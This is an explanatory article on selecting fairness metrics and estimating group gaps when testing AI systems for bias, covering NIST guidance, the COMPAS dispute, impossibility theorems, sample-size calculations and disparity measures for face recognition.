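# Choosing and validating fairness metrics when testing AI systems for bias

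## What NIST asked testers to settle, and the metrics on offer

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how an AI system treats or serves different groups or individuals. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts act on software's predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will do a job well. Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring bias in these systems. Some compare how often each group gets the favourable prediction, while others compare how often the system errs about each group. The same system can pass on one formula and fail on another, so the choice of metric may decide the result before anyone collects data. Testers also see only a sample of cases, so part of any gap between groups may be due to chance. The data may also measure something other than what the tester cares about, as when arrest records are used to measure crime.

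The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, took up these problems in March 2022 in Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) trace bias not only to skewed data but also to the way institutions work and the judgement of the people who build and use a system. They offer the publication as voluntary guidance and a first step towards something more detailed. Section 3.2, "How do we know what is right?", covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that people make on an AI system before and during its use.

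### What section 3.2 contains

A tester needs to know the right answers to count a system's mistakes, but those answers are often unknown. Labels are noisy, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Developers therefore use measurable proxies, such as time spent in a previous job for "employment suitability". More data helps with only part of this problem. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which lies in the model and shrinks as representative training data accumulates, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data themselves, for instance in how people assigned the labels.

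Developers often test a system in easier conditions than those of real use, and customers then use it for purposes nobody tested. Several US cities used an algorithm meant for pre-screening homeless people for housing as a full assessment tool, after which its developers began to phase it out. A system's scores may also depend on things unrelated to its purpose. When the German broadcaster BR24 examined a hiring product that was supposed to assess personality from voice, gestures and facial expressions, it found that candidates got higher scores for wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf. Data dredging makes such flaws harder to spot, because a team that adjusts enough settings on enough candidate models will eventually produce one that looks highly accurate on a standard dataset by chance.

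The paper recommends that testers consider the algorithm, the data and the fairness metric together, because it makes little sense to call an algorithm biased without reference to a task. Its best example is an advertisement for careers in science and engineering, which its makers meant to be gender-neutral. Over 20% more men than women saw it. The delivery algorithm minimised cost, and women cost more to reach because they make more household purchasing decisions. An auditor who read the code would have found that it minimised cost and had no rule about gender.

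Testers should also break performance down by demographic group and follow established legal standards. In US employment and consumer finance, practitioners have for decades used ordinary statistical tests (t-tests, chi-squared tests, regression coefficients) to look for differences in outcome between groups. Debiasing methods that use people's race or sex may also conflict with the ban on disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment of someone because of a protected characteristic. Above all, the NIST report treats fairness as dependent on the setting. "Context is everything," Schwartz said in NIST's news release accompanying the report.

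Section 3.2 has no procedure for choosing a metric. It lists seven categories of metric, from "fairness through unawareness" to equality of opportunity, followed by "etc.," and gives no formulas for them. It also has no rule for how many applicants from each group a comparison needs. In a box on the last page, NIST warns that certain fairness conditions cannot all be met at once except in special cases. NIST promised that formal guidance would follow, but that doesn't help a tester who has to assess a system this month.

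As far as NIST's listings show, SP 1270 has not been replaced. In May 2026 NIST still listed the report, by Schwartz and colleagues, among its publications, with no notice of withdrawal. Its better-known companion, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, and it includes fairness and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but did not mention SP 1270 in that instruction. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its Action Plan tasks in March, and in August its website still carried version 1.0, with a notice that a revised version was in progress. No revision appears to have come out since.

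### The basic rates in one example

Most of the metrics compare predictions with the truth. Suppose a tool shortlists job applicants, and the tester knows which applicants were suitable. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 suitable in A and 200 in B. The share of suitable people in a group is its base rate.

A true positive is a suitable applicant whom the tool shortlists, and a true negative is an unsuitable one whom it rejects. The errors are false positives (unsuitable, but on the shortlist) and false negatives (suitable, but rejected). Four rates follow from these counts, and most confusion about them is confusion about the denominator:

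- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the tool shortlists.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool shortlists.

The impact ratio then divides the selection rate of one group by that of the most selected group.

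| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
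| Impact ratio | 1 (most selected group) | 20%/50% = 0.4 |

The tool treats the two groups equally on two measures and unequally on two others. An employer who looks only at the shortlist sees no difference, because eight in ten of the people on it are suitable whichever group they come from. The tool also misses one in five suitable applicants in both groups. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. In hiring, that error benefits the applicant. In a tool that predicts crime, the same gap would mean that innocent members of group A come under suspicion four times as often as those of group B. The impact ratio is 0.4, half the value of 0.8 below which the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb in employment, treats a gap as a warning.

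Overall accuracy complicates the comparison further. The tool judges 80% of group A and 92% of group B correctly, so it is more accurate for the group it shortlists less often.

### Six definitions of fairness

NIST gives formulas for all six definitions below in its online Metrology Center, a catalogue of ways to measure AI systems. In these definitions, Ŷ is the prediction (1 for shortlisted), Y is the truth (1 for suitable) and G is the group.

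Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=B). The tool fails because it selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The formula doesn't include Y, whether a person was actually suitable, so testers can compute it when ground truth is missing. But a tool could satisfy demographic parity by selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other.

Equal opportunity requires that suitable people have the same chance of being shortlisted in each group: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=B). This means equal false negative rates, and the tool passes because it shortlists 80% of suitable applicants in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for unsuitable people, so the false positive rates must match too. The tool fails this test because its false positive rates are 20% and 5%. The counts in the table are enough to compute demographic parity,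 equal opportunity and equalized odds.

Calibration needs more than the table, because it concerns scores. Many tools give each person a number between 0 and 1 and shortlist everyone above a cut-off. Calibration within groups means that in every group, a fraction s of the people with a score of s have the outcome. Suppose the tool gave 0.8 to everyone it shortlisted, 0.2 to the applicants it rejected from group A and 0.05 to those it rejected from group B. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 400 of the 500 people shortlisted in group A are suitable, as are 100 of the 500 rejected, and in group B the figures are 160 of 200 and 40 of 800. Now suppose instead that the tool gave 0.2 to every rejected applicant in both groups. The scores would no longer be calibrated, because 0.2 would mean a 20% chance of being suitable in group A and a 5% chance in group B. But the shortlist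 and the table would be the same, so no one could tell from the table which tool produced it.

NIST's entry, "Test Fairness (Well-Calibration)", has a slightly weaker condition, P(Y=1 | S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=B), where S is the score. People with the same score must be equally likely to be suitable whichever group they are in, but that likelihood need not match the score. If, in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.8 were suitable, the tool would meet NIST's condition at that score but not calibration within groups.

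Individual fairness compares people rather than groups and requires that similar people get similar treatment. NIST lists it as "Fairness Through Awareness", defined as d(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ D(x, x′) for any two people x and x′, where M is the model, d measures how far apart its outputs are, and D measures how far apart the people are. If D puts two applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of reaching the shortlist may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The result therefore depends on D, which the formula doesn't specify. Someone has to decide, for example, how far apart a two-year gap in employment puts two applicants.

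Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person stay the same in an imagined world where that person belongs to a different group. To check this, the tester estimates unobserved background factors from what is known about an applicant, holds those factors fixed, changes the group, and works out how the change would alter everything that group membership affects, which might include schooling, address and work history. The tool then scores the altered applicant. These steps require a causal model, an explicit account of what influences what, and two testers with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same tool. Changing only the group on the application form is a much weaker check, because a tool that never uses that field would pass automatically.

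### The Metrology Center

The Metrology Center is part of NIST's SI Resource Center. "SI" replaced "AI" on the agency's pages after an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". Each entry has a name, a short definition, tags and usually references. In late November 2026 NIST labelled twelve of the entries "Fairness Evaluation".

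Eight of the twelve metrics are actual definitions of fairness, and NIST cites a 2021 survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues for all of them. They include the six above and two more. Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among people who share certain features, such as the same qualification, so the table is not enough to check it. Treatment equality requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. The shortlisting tool passes because the ratio is 1 in both groups, which illustrates how easily a tester could find some metric on which a given system looks fair.

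The remaining four metrics are general statistics. Linear and logistic regression coefficients help show whether group membership still predicts the outcome after controlling for other variables, and NIST suggests them as a follow-up to a simple comparison of groups. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by their pooled standard deviation, with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the thresholds for small, medium and large differences. For the shortlisting decisions, counted as 1 or 0, d is about 0.66, so a gap that falls far short of the four-fifths threshold is between medium and large on this scale. The twelfth entry, Cohen's kappa, measures how well two annotators agree. NIST lists close relatives such as Fleiss' kappa under "Annotator Agreement Evaluation", so the fairness label here looks like a mistake.

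Elsewhere, the catalogue includes fairness benchmarks for stereotypes in language models and for face recognition. It also includes a method called "Counterfactual Fairness Prompting", in which the tester keeps a task constant and varies the demographic group, language or dialect in the prompt. This method needs no causal model and tests a narrower property than counterfactual fairness.

The Center is more useful to testers than the bare list in SP 1270 because it includes formulas and a few thresholds, but it is no more help in choosing between metrics. NIST states that inclusion is not "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability", and it invites anyone with a GitHub account to submit further entries for public review. Equalized odds and calibration are tagged with the same characteristics and the same stages of a system's life. The page doesn't mention conflicts between metrics,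 although an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ between groups. SP 1270 had included a closely related warning in a box four years earlier.

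## Choosing a metric when the definitions conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu et al., 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have scored below 5 (48%, compared with 28% of Black defendants).

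Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded with a different metric, positive predictive value (PPV). Among defendants with high scores, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones reoffended, so a high score indicated roughly the same risk in both groups. Researchers call equal PPVs "predictive parity". In a separate reply, Anthony Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica replied that these measures suit the judges who use the scores, but that a defendant whom the program wrongly marks as a future criminal would see the matter very differently.

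### Why the metrics conflict

The two sides were arguing over numbers that depend on each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected them in one equation, where p is the base rate:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

The equation follows from counting. True positives make up p(1−FNR) of the group, and there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for each one. Dividing the false positives' share of the group by 1−p, the share of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the PPVs and false negative rates above, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match the published figures apart from rounding. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off, after critics had complained that ProPublica's was too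 low. If PPVs are equal but base rates differ, at least one of the error rates must differ between the groups.

ProPublica's base rates were too high because it mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall two-year recidivism rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the PPVs but barely changed the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only from people with the same outcome. A tester who chooses PPV therefore has to get the mix of outcomes in the sample right, which matters much less for FPR and FNR.

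In the shortlisting example, the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B. With a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, the false positive rate must be 20% in group A and 5% in group B. To lower group A's rate to 5% while still finding 80% of its suitable applicants, the tool has to cut its false positives there from 100 to 25, which raises group A's PPV to 94%, compared with 80% in group B. If it lowers the rate but keeps PPV at 80%, it has to reject 80% of group A's suitable applicants, compared with 20% of group B's. The employer can't raise group B's rate to 20% instead at the same PPV, because the rate would reach only 6.25% even if the tool shortlisted every suitable applicant in group B.

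Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: suitable people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unsuitable people. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, because a fraction s of the people with each score s are suitable.
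2. If suitable people average x and unsuitable people average y, the group's average is also px + (1−p)y.
3. Setting the two equal gives p(1−x) = (1−p)y.
4. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so this equation must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0.

Since scores run from 0 to 1, every suitable person must then score 1 and every unsuitable person 0, which is perfect prediction. The only alternative is equal base rates. The calibrated version of the shortlisting tool has neither perfect prediction nor equal base rates. Its suitable applicants have similar average scores, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, but its unsuitable applicants average 0.32 in group A and 0.09 in group B. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to human judges.

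A tester can resolve the conflict by giving up one of the requirements. If the tool doesn't have to be calibrated, it can have equal error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016. But US employers can't use this method to equalize error rates between races or sexes, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

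### The Pokémon theorem

Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of criteria, whichever ones it combines, can certify fairness while the groups' data differ, even if the base rates are equal.

One approach treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of averages. Any rule that turns an applicant's data into a number, such as 1 for "shortlisted" and 0 for "rejected", defines a criterion, which holds if the rule's average is the same in both groups. A mathematical tool called a characteristic kernel represents each group's whole distribution of data as a vector, and the two vectors are equal only when the distributions are. The difference between the vectors is δ. Each criterion becomes a direction v, and it holds when v is at right angles to δ, that is, when ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the distributions differ at all, δ is not zero, so the criterion that points along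 δ must fail, however many others hold.

Suppose everyone in one group has six years of experience, while half of the other group has two years and half has ten. The groups have the same average experience, but the share with more than eight years is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second.

The theorem covers two groups and excludes individual and causal definitions of fairness. It also applies only when the data can take infinitely many values. If the data can take only d values, d−1 well-chosen comparisons are enough. Each group in the shortlisting table has four cells, so three comparisons (base rate, FPR and FNR) would be enough for that table. The theorem does apply to the applicants' full records, for which a tester could always devise another comparison.

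Many of those comparisons would have nothing to do with fairness. The two groups might differ in their hobbies, for example, and a rule that counts hobbies would then be a violated criterion even if the tool never used them. Smola and Smola call the leftover difference "residual unfairness", but they concede in an appendix that whether it matters for a particular decision depends on the application. They have shown that a finite checklist can't prove that two groups' data are identical. Identical data is a much stronger condition than what most people mean by fairness, and few employers would expect groups of applicants to meet it.

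The leftover can also be too small to measure, as it was on COMPAS data after only two criteria. But those were the best two available, chosen by a computer as the directions in which the data vary most. A tester's two preferred metrics may not do as well.

### Settling for approximate fairness

All these proofs concern exact equality, which testers seldom need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let FPR, FNR and PPV each differ between groups by a small margin, such as five percentage points. They searched five real datasets, on subjects from school exams to loan defaults, for sets of people that a tool could select within the margin without losing precision. They found at least one such set for 29 of the 32 combinations of task and grouping. With a five-point margin, solutions existed when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed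 by 20.

Solutions were more likely to exist when base rates were near 50%. In US census data on travel time, base rates differed by 21 percentage points between racial groups, yet solutions existed as long as the tool selected no more than about 55% of people. In data from a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the overall base rate was 11%, an 18-point gap between rural and urban students ruled out any solution.

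The search used the true outcomes, which a deployed tool doesn't have. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that fair selections exist, but not how to train a model to find one.

The shortlisting example, with base rates 30 points apart, is harder than most of their cases, but it too has solutions. One is a more accurate tool. If it cut false positives from 100 to 40 in group A and from 40 to 26 in group B without losing any suitable applicants, the PPVs would be 91% and 86% and the false positive rates 8% and 3%, so the groups would be within five points of each other on both metrics. The other is a tool that shortlists far fewer applicants. If it kept PPV at 80% but shortlisted only a quarter of the suitable applicants in each group, the false positive rates would be about 6% and 1.6%. These are also within five points, but an unsuitable applicant from group A would still be four times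 as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. A margin in percentage points is easy to meet when the rates are small, so a tester should look at the ratio too.

Combining demographic parity with equal error rates sacrifices more of a tool's performance. For a yes-or-no tool, Smola and Smola bound the gap between the share of suitable people it selects and the share of unsuitable people it selects. The gap cannot exceed the sum of the difference in selection rates and the larger difference in error rates, divided by the difference in base rates. The shortlisting tool's gap is 60 points in group A and 75 in group B. With five-point margins on selection rates and error rates, it could be at most (5 + 5)/30, or about 33 points, so the employer would lose about half of the tool's ability to separate suitable from unsuitable applicants.

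### Which criterion matters

Philosophers have argued that some of the criteria can be dropped because they don't measure fairness. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It would be hard to treat people more fairly than that. Suppose half the coins in one room are marked 90% and half 10%, while in the other room half are marked 60% and half 40%. In both rooms, half the coins can be expected to land heads, yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates, and he rules out every criterion he considers except calibration within groups. Robert Long, also in 2021, calls equality of false positive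 rates morally irrelevant.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the tool treats its members. A group with many people just above the cut-off will have many false positives, even if the scores are accurate and the cut-off is the same for everyone. A difference in error rates between groups may therefore reflect how risk is spread within them more than how the tool treats them.

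In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates across groups. She argues that equal predictive accuracy is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns what the judge then does. The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects how much weight a decision-maker gives to each kind of harm. If that balance differs between groups, Hellman sees a reason to suspect unfairness and ask why, though she doesn't claim that the difference is unfair in itself.

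This claim is weaker than the one Hedden rejects, and the two are compatible. The coin example also assumes that every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Real tools lack such labels, and a hiring tool has only the information someone chose to collect. If developers gathered richer records on one group, that group's scores will spread out like the 90% and 10% coins, and the tool will make more errors about the other group because of a choice the developers could have made differently. A gap in error rates is therefore best treated as a finding that needs an explanation.

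Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and still produce calibrated scores while deliberately turning away creditworthy members of a minority. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz (2022) argue that calibration isn't always necessary either, since a failure of calibration may be unfair in one setting and harmless in another. For the shortlisting tool, such a failure is harmless unless the scores mislead a recruiter who sees them, because the shortlist is the same with or without calibrated scores.

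### Questions that decide the choice

None of these arguments justifies using one metric in every case, which supports NIST's view that the choice depends on context. A tester can still narrow the choice considerably by asking how the prediction affects people and who is harmed when it is wrong.

If a high score brings a penalty, false positives matter most to the people being scored. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants with high scores the longest allowed sentence and everyone else the shortest. She shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the gap between groups in average sentence equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. With the COMPAS rates and a difference of two years, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months more on average than white ones. A false negative, or missed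 reoffender, harms other people, and by the cost estimates she cites, it is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false positive. If a high score instead leads to extra support, as some US federal courts intend with their own risk tool, a false negative means that someone goes without help.

In the shortlisting example, a positive prediction leads to an interview. A suitable applicant whom the tool rejects loses a chance at the job, so the false negative rate is the natural main metric. That rate is 20% in both groups, so the tool passes. A false positive mostly wastes the employer's time. But if interview places are limited, the 100 unsuitable applicants from group A may be taking places from suitable people, so the tester should also report the gap in false positives.

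The tester also has to check whether the recorded outcome is reliable. FPR, FNR and PPV all depend on the label "suitable", so if biased managers assigned that label, all three would reflect their bias. In practice, the employer also can't calculate FNR unless it interviews a random sample of rejected applicants. Selection rates avoid both problems, so they are worth reporting even where demographic parity isn't the goal.

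US employment law starts from selection rates too. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and courts have often looked for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. With an impact ratio of 0.4 and a difference of about 14 standard deviations, the shortlisting tool fails both tests. It may still be legal, because under Title VII the employer can defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

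Federal enforcement of these rules has largely stopped. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aimed to eliminate liability for unequal effects without proof of intent, known as disparate-impact liability, "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigating such cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. One commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that AI hiring tools can have "inherent biases".

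In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office also regards a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the aim is to alter the racial balance, so tuning a tool towards equal selection rates is risky.

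The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and Title VII hasn't changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Some states and cities also require bias audits of hiring tools. The EEOC planned to rescind its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

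For the shortlisting tool, the tester should make the false negative rate the main metric and report it with the impact ratio and the evidence that the tool predicts job performance. If recruiters will see the scores, the tester should also check calibration. Before looking at any results, the tester should record the choice of metrics and the size of gap that would count as a failure.

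## Estimating group gaps that hold up when the test is repeated

After choosing a metric and a failure threshold, the tester has to estimate the gap from a sample, and a different sample would give a different gap. Suppose the employer in the shortlisting example follows up only 20 suitable people from group B and finds that the tool rejected 4 of them. The FNR is 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. (If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) These limits come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples:

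[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 0.2, n = 20 and z = 1.96, so the interval is 0.248 ± 0.168. A tool that misses anywhere from one in twelve to two in five suitable applicants could have produced this result.

### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the sample that a given power requires. With equal numbers of suitable people in the two groups, the number needed in each to detect a difference between false negative rates p₁ and p₂ is:

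n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For true rates of 20% and 25%, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875)/0.0025, or about 1,090 suitable people per group. Only one in five applicants from group B is suitable, so the tester needs about 1,090/0.2 = 5,450 applicants from that group. Half of group A's applicants are suitable, so the tester needs about 2,180 from group A. A test with 1,000 applicants per group, as in the original example, would detect this five-point gap only about 29% of the time.

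Comparing selection rates takes fewer people because every applicant counts toward them. For a model that predicts income from US census data, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true positive rates (1 − FNR) needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of selection rates. They also show that a fixed total sample should be divided between groups in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's metric. Here that means about 2,720 applicants from group A and 4,660 from group B, which reduces the total by only about 250 people.

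Allowing a tolerance quickly increases the sample size needed. If the tester accepts gaps of up to two points and wants to show that a true gap of five exceeds that limit, the denominator becomes 0.03² and the test needs about 3,030 suitable people per group.

A test may find no significant gap because it included too few people, so that result isn't evidence of fairness. An employer that wants to show its tool is fair should start by assuming that the gap is larger than the tolerance, then check whether the data rule this out. They do if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance.

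Some groups are too small to test. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group's selection rate with everyone else's. They use a normal approximation when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which simulates the selection rates that could plausibly have produced the counts. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when at least 9 are rejected. If the tool rejects 90% of applicants, the test would not detect a disadvantage even in a group of 34 people who were all rejected.

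Ferrara and colleagues' test checks only whether the gap is zero, so with enough applicants even a trivial gap will fail. They present the test as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds such as the four-fifths rule, but the tester still has to decide how large a gap matters.

### Gaps across many groups

Suppose a tester measures the FNR in ten groups, each with 100 suitable people, and the true rate is 20% in all of them. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are about 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so the tester can expect a gap of about 12 points from chance alone. A gap of that size would usually be significant in an ordinary test on just those two groups, because the test is designed for pairs chosen before seeing the results.

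Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six common ways of summarising gaps across many groups all exaggerate them. The effect is worst when groups are small, so a model can appear more biased by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands. For the variance between groups, the size of the exaggeration is known:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

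The correction subtracts the last term. In the ten-group example, the observed variance would average 16 squared percentage points and the squared standard error is also 16, so the difference would average zero.

Testers often compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing data, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each. The original data already contain sampling noise and every redraw adds more, so to get an interval for the corrected variance, the tester has to subtract roughly twice as much. The exact amount for a measured rate Y in a group of n people is 2Y(1−Y)/n − Y(1−Y)/n², averaged over the groups.

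Lum and colleagues tested this "double-corrected" estimator on simulated data with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the true variance was zero. The double-corrected 95% intervals contained zero in more than 99% of simulations, while intervals without the second correction never did. When accuracy differed between groups, the double-corrected intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 95% of simulations, compared with 60% to 68% for a single correction and 10% to 15% for no correction.

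The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. For a model that predicted income from US census records, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove that the model treated the groups equally, because some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age band, which had only 0.1% of the test data.

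A variance also doesn't show which group fares worst, so the tester still needs an estimate for each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a way to estimate results for groups of fewer than 25 people by fitting a single regression instead of analysing every group separately. Dropping small groups would remove from the audit some of the people it is meant to protect. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects on moral grounds to any method that lowers the standard of fairness to make estimation possible. Reporting a small group's estimate with a wide interval avoids both problems.

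### Ratios and differences in face recognition

Even when error rates are exact, the conclusion about bias can depend on the formula that summarises them. Face recognition is the clearest case because its two error rates are on very different scales. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that an algorithm wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

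Suppose the false match rate is 0.00001 in one group and 0.0001 in another. The second rate is ten times the first, although the difference of 0.00009 looks negligible. If software compares a person with photos of 10,000 strangers, it will return an average of 0.1 false matches for someone in the first group and one for someone in the second. In a police search, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

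Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions. If the two rates fell to 0.000002 and 0.00005, the difference would shrink by almost half while the ratio rose from 10 to 25. The World Health Organization's guide *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* describes the same conflict in health statistics and recommends looking at each group's figures as well as the summaries.

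Researchers have proposed a single score of each kind. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences:

1 − [α × (largest difference in FMR) + (1−α) × (largest difference in FNMR)]

NIST's Inequity Rate uses ratios:

(highest FMR/lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR/lowest FNMR)^(1−α)

In both formulas, α is the weight given to false matches, between 0 and 1. An algorithm with equal error rates across groups scores 1 on either measure, and unequal ones score lower on the Fairness Discrepancy Rate and higher on the Inequity Rate. The table uses α = 0.5 to compare two imaginary algorithms. Both have FNMRs of 2% in one group and 3% in the other, but only one has the tenfold gap in false matches.

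| Measure | Tenfold gap in FMR | No gap in FMR |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.994955 | 0.995000 |
| Inequity Rate | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Worst FMR / geometric mean | 3.16 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient of FMR | 0.82 | 0 |

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate barely reflects the gap. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real error rates. They copied the rates by hand from NIST's 2019 tests of 126 algorithms on eight groups defined by race and gender. With α = 0.5, over 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1, and the score depended almost entirely on false non-matches. False matches had equal influence only when α was above 0.99.

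The Inequity Rate separated the algorithms better, with scores from 2.4 to 26.4 at α = 0.5. But it has no upper limit, and it is undefined if any group has an error rate of zero. A measured zero is quite likely when errors are this rare, and it may reflect the sample more than the algorithm. Even 100,000 comparisons without a false match are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.00003.

Howard and colleagues proposed a third score based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1 and can handle zeros, but the choice of groups can distort it. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10, and a coefficient of 0.

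NIST reviewed the options in Interagency Report 8429, a draft from July 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the agency found no measure perfectly suited to its results. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product, so one very high rate raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.) On this measure, almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but their scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The developer Corsight AI announced equal false match rates for Black and white test groups, but its algorithm's worst group still had a false match rate about 20 times the geometric mean.

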